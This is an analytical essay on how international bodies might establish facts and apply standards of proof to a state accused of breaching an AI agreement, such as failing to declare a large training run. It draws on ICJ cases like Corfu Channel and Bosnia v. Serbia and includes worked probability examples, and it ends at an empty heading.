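# Fact-finding and standards of proof in disputes over alleged breaches of AI agreements

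## What an accusation of breaking an AI commitment would have to show

In international law, fact-finding means establishing what happened when two states disagree about it. The standard of proof is how sure a decision-maker must be before treating a fact as established. Courts, inspectors and trade panels have dealt with both for decades in disputes over borders, nerve gas, subsidies and uranium. Governments have only begun to make commitments to one another about artificial intelligence (AI), but a commitment that matters will eventually lead to an accusation that someone broke it.

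Four existing bodies, none designed with AI in mind, show how such an accusation might be handled. The International Court of Justice settles legal disputes between states that accept its authority. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons investigates the use of poison gas, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, and panels of the World Trade Organization rule on trade complaints. The facts such a body would need to establish depend on what the states promised, and it helps to identify those facts before asking how sure the body would need to be.

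### What states have promised one another

The hardest promise to pin down concerns military AI. The American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain two different promises. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the other is that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. An automatic system that shot down a single drone without anyone's approval would break the first promise but probably not the second.

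The Chinese account is different again and mentions no agreement about military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Official summaries of summits often leave things out, so the omission is not a denial. But an accuser relying on the agreement would first have to prove its wording, and the main evidence would be a television interview given by one side. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

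A commitment can bind states without a signed treaty if they meant to take on a legal duty. The evidence for that intention is their words and the setting. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given in conversation. In 1994 that court's successor, the International Court of Justice, treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement. Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed vary with the speaker, and nobody has produced a text. The sensible reading is that they made a political promise, with no legal force and no means of checking compliance.

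Checking would be hard in any case, because the debris of a strike looks the same whether or not an officer approved it, and the records that would show the difference are inside the accused state's own command system. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem, namely how to turn a broad goal for governing AI into a concrete claim that someone can check. "A human is involved" is far too vague to be such a claim, because it doesn't specify how the human is involved, at what point, or with how much time to say no.

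The other American-Chinese commitment concerns accidents and emergencies. On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The presidents met in Washington later that week, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, recorded that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Both governments then published lists of what they had settled, and both lists included the channel, so it is no longer just an American proposal.

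The two lists nearly match. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". It also puts the next round of talks "by" November where the Chinese text has "in" November. These differences are harmless, but the omissions in both texts matter more. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the channel one sentence, which doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or require reporting at all. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, called the Chinese statement "light on details". On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US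 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A government could set up this channel, never use it, and still comply with every word of the September text. If it hid a serious incident, the other side could fairly complain of bad faith but would have very little basis for a legal case.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, plainly intended to create legal duties. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. China took no part in drafting it. A signature alone commits a state to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose. The full duties apply only to states that have ratified, and only once five signatories, including at least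 three Council members, have done so. Anyone accusing a state of breaching the convention would have to start by checking the official register of ratifications and the dates in it.

The convention covers the effect of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and does not limit model size. Monitoring consists mainly of reports that the parties write about themselves and send to a conference of the parties. If two parties disagree about the convention's meaning or application, they are to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose, including the conference. The dispute clause does not give either party the right to take the other to court.

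A company's promise does not create an obligation between states. In July 2023, for instance, seven American firms promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release. If one of them broke that promise, the American government could complain, and a regulator might treat the broken promise as deception of the public. Another country could not use the promise as grounds for either response, because the firms had promised it nothing. A company's pledge can still be useful evidence in a dispute between states, for example of what the company knew about its model's risks.

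### Weights, training runs and FLOP

None of these commitments limits how states or companies build AI models. Proposals for stricter agreements often include such limits, usually based on the amount of computation used, so discussing them requires a few technical terms.

A current AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. They determine what the model produces when given a question or a task, so a thief who copies the file has the model. The weights start out more or less random and become useful through a training run, in which a computer system feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training usually happens in a data centre, which is one or more buildings full of computer chips, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running.

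FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is the unit for counting that work. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

computing work ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. One can also estimate the total from the hardware. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2022 achieved in practice, 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days. That is a month for 10,000 chips, or most of a year for 1,000.

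The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. By public estimates, the largest training runs passed that level in 2023. Such a threshold is easy to write down but hard to enforce, because from outside, a data centre that spends a month training a model can look much like one that spends the month answering customers' questions. The company holds the figures needed to calculate how much computation went to each.

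### A fictional dispute

Suppose States A and B have joined a treaty that requires notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP. No such treaty exists, though researchers have drafted some. State A says that a company in State B carried out such a run at an undeclared site, and that the resulting model, M, was derived from a model that State A owns and restricts access to. State B denies both claims.

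These are two separate charges. The treaty, as described, requires notice of large runs but has no rule against copying a model. A must therefore either base the charge about M's origin on some other obligation or use the copying only as evidence about the run.

A more serious problem is that proving the copying can weaken the charge that the company failed to report a large training run, because deriving one model from another often takes less computing. If the company obtained the weights of A's model and trained them a little further, A had already done most of the computing. If the company instead used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, it may also have needed much less computing than a developer starting from nothing. B can therefore deny the copying and also argue that, if it did happen, the run was too small to report. A can still win on both charges,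 but it has to prove the size of the run separately.

### Taking the accusation apart

The usual starting point in law is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches an international obligation and the law treats that conduct as the state's own. Dividing this test into smaller parts helps when considering evidence, because the proof of each part comes from a different source.

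**The obligation.** A has to show that the treaty bound B at the time of the run. The evidence is the treaty's text, B's ratification and the date of entry into force. This is normally easy to show, but timing can complicate it. If the company began the run in March and the treaty took effect for B in April, the parties will argue over whether a duty to give notice covers a run already under way. As things stand, an accuser relying on the Shenzhen understanding would probably fail at this step.

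**The act.** The accuser must show that a training run took place, that it exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and that B gave no notice. Checking the third point means looking through the file of notices. The first two need technical evidence, such as electricity use, chip deliveries, the data centre's own logs, or M itself. Evidence for one of these two does not establish the other. Satellite pictures of a large new building with heavy cooling suggest that computing is taking place there, but they don't show the size of any single run.

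Identification means establishing who physically did the act. The owner of a data centre may not have trained the model there, since companies rent computing power from one another, often across borders. The American chip restrictions that AsiaOne reported in November extend to data centres outside China because Chinese firms can rent the machines there. An overhead image of the building is therefore not enough, and A needs rental contracts, payment records, staff accounts or the testimony of someone who worked on the project.

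Attribution is the legal step of treating the actor's conduct as a state's. It requires another kind of evidence, about who owns the company, who gave it orders and whether it was exercising public powers. How much of this evidence A needs depends on the treaty's wording. If the treaty makes each state responsible for giving notice of every large run on its territory, the failure to notify is B's own, and it hardly matters whether the company took orders from anyone. If the duty covers only runs that a state itself conducts, A will lose unless it can tie the company to the government.

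An accuser only sometimes has to prove knowledge or intent. If a treaty simply requires states to give notice of any training run above an agreed threshold, a state that fails to do so is in breach even if its government didn't know about the run. But the Genocide Convention requires an intent to destroy a group, and an AI treaty could well forbid a state only from "knowingly" permitting a secret run. The accusing state would then need to show what officials in the other state knew, using internal messages, a defector or intercepted calls. Such evidence is among the most difficult to get and the most awkward to show to anyone else.

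A could therefore have excellent evidence and still leave part of its case unproven. A laboratory analysis that firmly tied M to A's model would not show where the company trained M, how much computing that took, or what B's ministers knew.

### Facts, law and politics

Three jobs follow an accusation, and in many disputes different people do them. Fact-finders establish what happened at the site. A legal decision-maker decides whether those facts amount to a breach. Governments then choose how to respond. They may impose sanctions, withdraw from the treaty, strike a quiet bargain or do nothing.

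Fact-finding stalls when the accused controls the evidence, as B does here. B can refuse entry, or let inspectors in after the company has wiped the machines. B can also say, perhaps truthfully, that the logs contain trade secrets.

Even complete agreement on the facts may not settle the dispute. Suppose B opens everything to inspectors, and the records show that the company trained M in two stages of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, with a three-week pause between them. Whether that was one run above the treaty's threshold or two runs below it depends on how the treaty is interpreted, which inspectors cannot settle by gathering more facts. There may be nobody with the power to decide, since states do not have to appear before an international court unless they have consented to its jurisdiction in some form.

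States can block enforcement of a ruling, and they can also act on an alleged breach without one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. No court ever ruled on the dispute over the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

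An accuser may also decide that the charge is not worth making. In the September list from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the AI channel is item seven of eight, and item five is an arrangement to cut tariffs on US$30 billion of goods. A government that believed the other side had concealed an AI incident would have to consider whether a public accusation was worth risking the tariff deal, and it might well keep the evidence private.

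## Burden of proof and degrees of certainty

The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and it normally rests on whoever asserts that fact. In the fictional dispute, State A says that a company in State B trained model M in a run above 10^25 FLOP, so A has to prove the size of the run. If the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided, A loses on that point, even if B has not shown that the run was small.

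The standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough, and the burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short of that standard. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) notes that some legal systems use "burden of proof" for both.

Admissibility is whether the decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much it counts. Common law countries such as England and the United States have rules, designed largely for juries, that exclude some kinds of evidence. Civil law countries such as France and Germany mostly admit everything and trust professional judges to decide how much weight to give it. International courts are closer to the civil law approach. Suppose a former employee gives A a screenshot of the company's training log. An international court would probably admit it, but would give it little weight if nobody could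 confirm where it came from. The decision-maker applies the standard of proof only afterwards, to all the evidence on a fact together.

### From suspicion to near-certainty

The lowest level is suspicion, which justifies little more than asking questions. The next level is "reasonable grounds to believe", which requires enough reliable information for a careful person to believe the charge, though other explanations may remain open. Most international investigative bodies, including the chemical weapons investigators, use this standard.

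On the balance of probabilities, a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not, or above 50%. English courts use this standard in ordinary civil cases, and American courts call it the preponderance of the evidence. For some civil claims, such as fraud, American courts apply a stricter standard, "clear and convincing evidence", which requires the fact to be highly probable. This standard has no agreed figure, though lawyers who offer one often say about 75%.

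Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means near-certainty. Bills reports that commentators usually put this standard at 90% or 95%, and some put it as high as 98%.

A satellite picture of a large new building with heavy cooling would give A a suspicion. Contracts showing that the company had rented thousands of chips there might amount to reasonable grounds. To be much more certain than that, A would probably need the data centre's logs or a witness from the project.

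### What one alarm is worth, and what three are worth

Suppose that 5% of cases like this one involve a breach, and that A has an indicator, such as a jump in a site's electricity use, that appears in 90% of breaches and 5% of innocent cases. Of 100,000 cases, 5,000 would be breaches and 95,000 would be innocent. The table shows what happens if A has up to three such indicators and all of them appear.

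| Alarms | Breaches with that many alarms | Innocent cases with that many alarms | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| Two | 4,050 | about 238 | 94.5% |
| Three | 3,645 | about 12 | 99.7% |

One alarm from a fairly good indicator leaves the chance of a breach just below even. Innocent cases outnumber breaches by 19 to 1, so the 5% of innocent cases that trigger an alarm slightly outnumber the 90% of breaches that do. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by 18 (90% divided by 5%), taking them from 1 to 19 before any alarm to 18 to 19 after one, about 17 to 1 after two and about 307 to 1 after three. With one alarm, A would narrowly fail on the balance of probabilities. With three, it would satisfy any of the figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

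All of this assumes that the indicators are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. If A's three reports all repeat what one informant said, A has only one alarm, and the chance of a breach is still 49%. Even partial overlap makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. Suppose that whenever the first indicator gives a false alarm, the second has a 50% chance of doing so too, instead of 5%. Both alarms would then occur in about 2,375 innocent cases and 4,050 breaches, so the chance of a breach would be 63% instead of 94.5%.

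Evidence overlapped in this way in the Oil Platforms case, in which Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. Some of the evidence that Iran had used the platforms to help lay mines came from several sources, and some was "mere repetition from a single source", as Higgins (2003) wrote in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins*. Higgins criticized the Court for making no attempt to distinguish the two.

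Separate sources can also mislead in the same way if they share an innocent explanation. A data centre used to answer customers' questions could account for the electricity readings, the heat image and the record of chip deliveries, so together they would be much weaker evidence than the table suggests. A would do better to look for a second indicator that a busy but innocent data centre would not produce, such as testimony from a member of the training team.

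### Why international bodies rarely give a number

Judges and investigators almost never publish calculations of probability. Neither the Statute of the International Court of Justice nor the Court's rules mention a standard of proof, as Farnelli (2022) observes in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*. Farnelli adds that lawyers who speak of probability generally mean the strength of a belief or of the reasons for it, which is a legal rather than a mathematical idea.

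International judges also come from countries with different standards of proof. Kinsch (2009), in *On the Uncertainties Surrounding the Standard of Proof*, contrasts the English balance of probabilities with the French and German position, under which the judge must in principle be convinced even in a civil case, a standard that French judges don't express as a percentage. Kinsch quotes a 1994 writer on the European Court of Justice who suspected that each of its judges had once applied the standard of the country where they trained. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, since Bills cites research that found no significant difference in results between the two traditions. Judges who agree that A has proved its case may well be unable to agree on a percentage.

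A further obstacle in a dispute about AI is that nobody knows the inputs. The 5% in the example is invented. A might say 20%, pointing to B's past conduct, and B might say 1%. One alarm makes a breach 82% likely using A's figure and 15% likely using B's. No record of past secret training runs exists to settle which figure is closer.

Percentages would also show that a judge can find every fact proved even when the claim as a whole is probably false. Suppose A establishes each of three facts with 70% confidence: that a run took place, that any such run exceeded the threshold, and that the company was responsible. A judge who tests each fact separately on the balance of probabilities will find all three proved. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 34%.

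Finally, a percentage doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Bills takes this point from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the amount of evidence its "weight", a different sense of the word from the one above. A 70% estimate based on a single meter reading could fall sharply when the next document arrives, while one reached after a year's investigation probably won't. Bills argues that the more serious the case, the higher the probability and the more evidence a court should want.

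A body must still state its standard in words. Kinsch remarks that a standard which varies at a tribunal's unfettered discretion "is anything but a standard". This matters in practice because B can't know what it has to answer unless it knows whether investigators found a breach likely or nearly certain.

### Do graver charges need stronger proof?

Higgins found one point of general agreement in the Court's earlier cases: "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be" in the evidence. The opinion reports this rule without defending it, and complains that it gives the parties very little guidance. The usual defence, which Bills sets out in terms of the cost of mistakes, goes roughly like this:

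1. Decision-makers who accept anything short of certainty will sometimes condemn an innocent state.
2. A higher standard reduces the number of false findings, at the price of missing more real breaches.
3. A false finding does more harm when the charge is grave, because it can bring sanctions or the end of a treaty.
4. The harm from missing a real breach does not grow as fast.
5. Graver charges should therefore have a higher standard.

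A little algebra shows how much depends on step 4. Let p be the chance that a breach occurred, F the cost of a false finding and M the cost of a missed breach. Finding a breach has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and finding none has an expected cost of p × M. Finding a breach is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If the harm of wrongly finding a breach (F) equals the harm of missing one (M), the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary civil case. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If F is therefore ten times M, the threshold is 91%, close to the usual figures for criminal cases. A graver charge raises the threshold only if it increases F by a larger proportion than M. If both increase by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same, and if M increases by a larger proportion, it falls.

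That is far from obvious for a dangerous AI model. If the undeclared run produced a model that could help people attack power grids, missing it might be three times as bad as wrongly accusing B, and the threshold would then fall to 25%. Kinsch notes that some writers on human rights likewise use the gravity of a violation to argue for a lower standard of proof, while more conservative lawyers use it to argue for a higher one. Judge Giovanni Bonello of the European Court of Human Rights took the first view, writing in a case about a death in police custody that such cases called for "the highest level of protection, rather than the highest level of proof".

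Deterrence also matters, and some scholars argue for setting the standard of proof at whatever level best deters violations. Bills is sceptical, because people rarely consult the rules of evidence before deciding how to behave. States are more likely to consult them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan their inspection schemes around a state that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it, and such a state would certainly care how much proof its accusers needed.

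In the earlier example, however, a 25% threshold would allow a finding of breach on one alarm, and more than half of the states condemned on one alarm would be innocent. Few governments would join a treaty on those terms. Kinsch makes a related objection to low standards in human rights cases, arguing that courts end up compensating some people who were never victims along with those who were, and that a condemnation carries less moral force when the judges themselves doubt the facts.

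Another defence of the rule is that grave breaches are rarer, so it takes more evidence to make one believable. As Kinsch describes it, the highest English court seems to have settled on roughly this view in 2008, keeping a single civil standard while allowing that some events are inherently less likely than others. In the worked example, the 5% starting figure already accounts for rarity, so raising the standard as well would count it twice. It is also doubtful that graver breaches of an AI treaty would be rarer, since a state could gain a large advantage from a secret training run but gains nothing by filing a notice a week late.

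The best reply to the objection about missed breaches is that the standard of proof should depend on the consequence of the finding, not on the charge. Bills treats the gravity of an allegation and the severity of what follows from it as separate reasons for a stricter standard. In A's dispute, the charge is the same whether A wants an explanation, an inspection or sanctions, but the harm from a mistake varies greatly. A mistaken inspection might disrupt the company for a week and put its trade secrets at some risk, while mistaken sanctions could cost B billions and wreck the treaty. So suspicion could be enough for a formal question, reasonable grounds for an inspection, and clear and convincing evidence for sanctions. This would let states act early against a dangerous run without condemning anyone on weak evidence.

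Fact-finders seldom control what governments do with their findings. Newspapers may treat a report of "reasonable grounds" for suspicion as proof, and governments may impose sanctions because of it. Being publicly named is itself a penalty, and it grows with the gravity of the charge, so the old rule that graver charges need stronger proof still partly applies. Even so, tying the standard of proof to the consequence is the better approach, provided that the treaty specifies in advance which level of proof permits which response.

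### Proving that no run took place

B says no undeclared run took place, but it may be unable to prove this even if it is true. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence. If B opens one data centre to inspectors, A can reply that the run took place in another.

Not every negative is hard to prove. A's own case includes the claim that B gave no notice of the run, which A can prove from the file of notices because the file is complete. It is hard to prove that no undeclared run took place anywhere in B, because nobody has a complete list of places to look.

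A search that finds nothing is still evidence against a breach. In the worked example, the probability of a breach falls from 5% to about 0.6% if the indicator is not triggered. However, this applies only to runs the indicator can detect, and a state that knew about the indicator would try to avoid triggering it.

Under the ordinary rule, A must prove the breach it alleges. The argument for reversing the burden is that B has access to the records and A doesn't, and Bills lists easier access to evidence among the accepted grounds for a reversal. But a full reversal would find innocent states in breach whenever their records were incomplete. It would also encourage states to make accusations to see a rival's secrets.

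Iraq shows the risk of requiring a state to prove that it has disarmed. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare its banned weapons and give them up under supervision. Iraq destroyed many of them in secret and kept poor records, so it couldn't later show that they were gone. The United States and Britain cited the gaps in its account before they invaded in 2003, and searches after the invasion found no militarily significant stocks.

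Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors cope with the problem. Inspectors start from a state's declaration, which contains definite claims they can check. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also check how much of its computing power B can account for, because computing power is finite and the more B accounts for, the less is left for a secret run.

To illustrate the last method, suppose B has 100,000 chips of the 2022 kind, which together provide 36.5 million chip-days a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days on them, or roughly 0.8% of that total. Inspectors could rule out a run of that size on those chips during the year only if B left less than 0.8% of their time unexplained. With newer, faster chips, the unexplained share would have to be smaller still. The calculation fails if B has chips that nobody has counted, and Harack and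 colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production could make such an account misleading.

This suggests a fairer division of the burden. A should have to prove the secret run, but the treaty could separately require B to declare its chips and account for their use. B would then have to produce records it should already have, but wouldn't have to prove that no secret run took place anywhere on its territory. If B failed to produce the records, A could charge it with breaching that duty. Such a breach is much easier to prove than a hidden training run and would justify a milder response.

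## How the International Court of Justice establishes facts

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. Its fifteen judges have no investigators, so they rely mostly on the documents, witnesses and experts that the two sides present.

Two states may agree to submit a particular dispute to the Court. A state may also file a declaration accepting in advance the Court's authority over most legal disputes. More than 70 states have one, but the United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and China has none. The most likely route for a dispute about AI is therefore a clause in the AI treaty that sends disagreements to the Court.

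The Genocide Convention has such a clause, and The Gambia used it in 2019 to sue Myanmar over its army's attacks on the Rohingya minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. The Court rejected the objection in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), because every party to the Convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. Suppose the treaty that States A and B joined had a similar clause, and the judges read the duty to give notice of large training runs as one that each party owes to all the others. A third state could then bring the case, even if nobody had copied its models.

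The Court's Statute gives the judges some powers to gather evidence themselves. Under Article 48, they organise the taking of evidence. Article 49 lets them ask either side for a document or an explanation and record a refusal, but it sets no penalty for refusing. Article 50 lets them appoint any person or organisation to carry out an inquiry or give an expert opinion. They can also visit a site, and first did so in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

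The Court uses its own fact-finding powers sparingly. According to Just Security, an American forum on law and security, it usually chooses between the parties' own explanations of the evidence. Another Just Security article explains that the burden of proof stays on the state that sues throughout the case, even if the accused state files nothing.

### Corfu Channel and facts inside another state's borders

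In its first contested case, the Court had to decide what a state could prove about events on territory it didn't control. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Albanian waters of the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the strait without Albania's permission and found 22 moored mines. Britain sued, and the Court ruled on Albania's responsibility in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949).

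The boldest of Britain's accounts of how the mines got there was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships shortly before the explosions, but much of the rest of his testimony was hearsay. According to the ICJ's summary, a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than this, and the origin of the mines remained "a matter for conjecture".

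Britain's fallback argument in the Corfu Channel case was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that the presence of mines in a state's waters does not make that state responsible or shift the burden of proof to it. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible to obtain, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The Court gave such evidence special weight when a series of linked facts leads "logically to a single conclusion" (Institute for International Law and Justice, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case*, 2016).

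Part of that series was Albania's vigilance. It had protested about foreign ships in the strait, and in May 1946 its coastal guns had fired towards two British cruisers. The other part was whether a lookout could have seen the minelaying, and the judges sought their own expert advice on this. *International Court of Justice*, a note in the journal *International Organization*, records that on 17 December 1948 they appointed naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands to report on eight technical points. The judges later sent the officers to the coast to test what a person could see and hear at night. The officers concluded that Albania's lookouts, if they were at their normal posts, would have noticed the minelaying. By eleven votes to five, the Court held that Albania had known of the minefield and was responsible for the explosions because it had failed to warn shipping.

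The rule lets a state use more kinds of evidence, but it doesn't lower the certainty the judges require. Under the same judgment, inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

State A could invoke the rule because the data centre and its logs are in B. The rule would help A less if A had to prove that B's government knew about the training run, because a run inside a building that may be busy all year is harder to notice than ships laying mines off a guarded shore. To argue as Britain did, A would have to show that B watches its data centres about as closely as Albania watched the strait, for example by licensing chips or collecting monthly reports on their use.

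The Court consulted experts again later in 1949 to calculate what Albania owed. It appointed a Dutch rear-admiral and the Dutch navy's director of construction, and in its order, available from WorldCourts, it required both men to promise not to disclose any secrets they learned. Such a promise would matter to B, whose company will surely say that its training code is a trade secret. The experts valued the wrecked destroyer *Saumarez* at £716,780, but the Court awarded only the £700,087 Britain had claimed for it, because it can't give a state more than it asks for.

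The judges have appointed experts in only a few cases since. In 2016 they sent two to inspect a stretch of coast claimed by both Costa Rica and Nicaragua, and in 2020 they appointed four to help value war damage in the Congo.

### Which sources the judges trust

The fullest early guide to the Court's view of sources is the case Nicaragua brought against the United States in 1984 for backing rebels and mining its harbours. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point, and took no further part. Article 53 of the Statute still required the judges to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claim was well founded in fact, even with no opponent to test it.

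In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the Court accepted newspaper reports as support for facts that other evidence established, but not as proof on their own. Multiple reports that came from a single source counted for no more than that source. The judges gave most credit to officials who admitted something damaging to their own side, and they discounted ministers' testimony in favour of their own government.

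In Armed Activities, a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda, the Court in 2005 added a preference for records made at the time by people with direct knowledge. It was wary of evidence a party had prepared for the case. Some of the most damaging evidence came from a Ugandan judicial commission under Justice David Porter, which had questioned witnesses about the plunder of Congolese gold and diamonds. The Court relied on the commission's report when it held Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers. The Congo also alleged that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on Kitona, on the far side of the country, but the Court found this unproven.

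For State A, these preferences would work out roughly as follows.

| What A might file | Probable weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that the data centre produced during the run | High | They date from the time and nobody made them for the case |
| A speech in which B's energy minister admits that the site trained a very large model | High | The admission hurts B |
| An engineer from the project who testifies in The Hague | Moderate to high | The engineer has direct knowledge, but questioning may expose a grudge or a gap in memory |
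| A report that A's own analysts wrote for the case | Low without support | A has an interest in the result |
| Twenty news articles about one leaked memo | Low | They amount to a single source |

A will probably have plenty of the last two kinds. The first is in B's hands.

### When the experts disagree

Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over pulp mills on the river that forms their border, and each side filed large amounts of data on water quality. The scientists who had produced the data spoke for their governments as counsel, so the other side couldn't cross-examine them. In its 2010 judgment the Court said it would have preferred to hear them as expert witnesses, but it assessed the data itself.

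The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform the river commission it shared with Argentina before authorising the mills. Argentina lost its pollution claim because the Court saw "no conclusive evidence" that the one mill in operation had harmed the river. Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented, arguing that the Court should have used Article 50 to appoint its own experts instead of settling a scientific dispute unaided.

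The split result is a useful guide for A. Argentina could prove from dates and documents that Uruguay had failed to inform the commission, without winning any argument about chemistry. A can prove only part of its charge this way, because the file of notices can't establish that a run above 10^25 FLOP took place, and experts will disagree about whether one did.

The Court dealt with experts better in Whaling in the Antarctic (2014). Australia claimed that Japan's whaling programme was commercial hunting presented as science. Both sides called scientists as witnesses and cross-examined the other side's. The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable given its stated aims, and declined to rule on what makes good science or on the motives of Japanese officials.

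Japan's own figures then provided much of the evidence against it. The programme called for about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Over the first seven seasons Japan caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and in one later season it took just 103 minke whales. It still kept the same targets and said that the research was going well. Even Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, conceded that the Japanese scientists hadn't always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research.

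A could use the same method to test B's most likely defence, that the data centre was answering customers' questions. Answering takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. With a model of 100 billion weights, 10^25 operations would produce about 50 trillion tokens, or 50 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Chips usually work much less efficiently when they answer questions than when they train, but even if the site managed only a tenth of that output, B's company should have records of about five billion answers. The method's weakness is that A needs the company's bills, which B holds. If they show only a few million answers, the explanation fails, and the judges don't need to decide which side's computer scientists are better.

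### Fully conclusive evidence

The Court set out its strictest standard of proof in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, which arose from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. It held that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and that the judges must be fully convinced.

Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group, at least in part, and governments rarely write such an intent down. The Court was willing to infer it from a pattern of conduct, but only if the pattern could point to nothing else. In Croatia v. Serbia (2015), it explained that this meant intent had to be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, warns that arguments about the Court's approach often confuse the standard of proof with this rule about inference and with the question of whether intent means purpose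 or mere knowledge. An AI treaty could easily involve the standard of proof without the other two issues.

Bosnia met the test only for Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. Even there, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide, but not for committing it. Croatia didn't meet the test. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed many Croats, but thought the pattern could reasonably reflect a plan to drive them out.

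In the Bosnia judgment, the Court also applied a different standard to the charges that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. It required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". The standard can therefore vary within one case, depending on what the state is accused of doing.

When the Court ruled in 2007, a United Nations criminal tribunal had already tried some of the people responsible. The Court treated the tribunal's trial findings as highly persuasive, because defence lawyers had cross-examined the witnesses and the tribunal had applied the criminal standard of proof. The Court did not give that weight to a prosecutor's decision to include a charge in an indictment. No comparable tribunal exists for training runs, so a court hearing A's claim would have to start from the raw evidence.

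### The Gambia v. Myanmar

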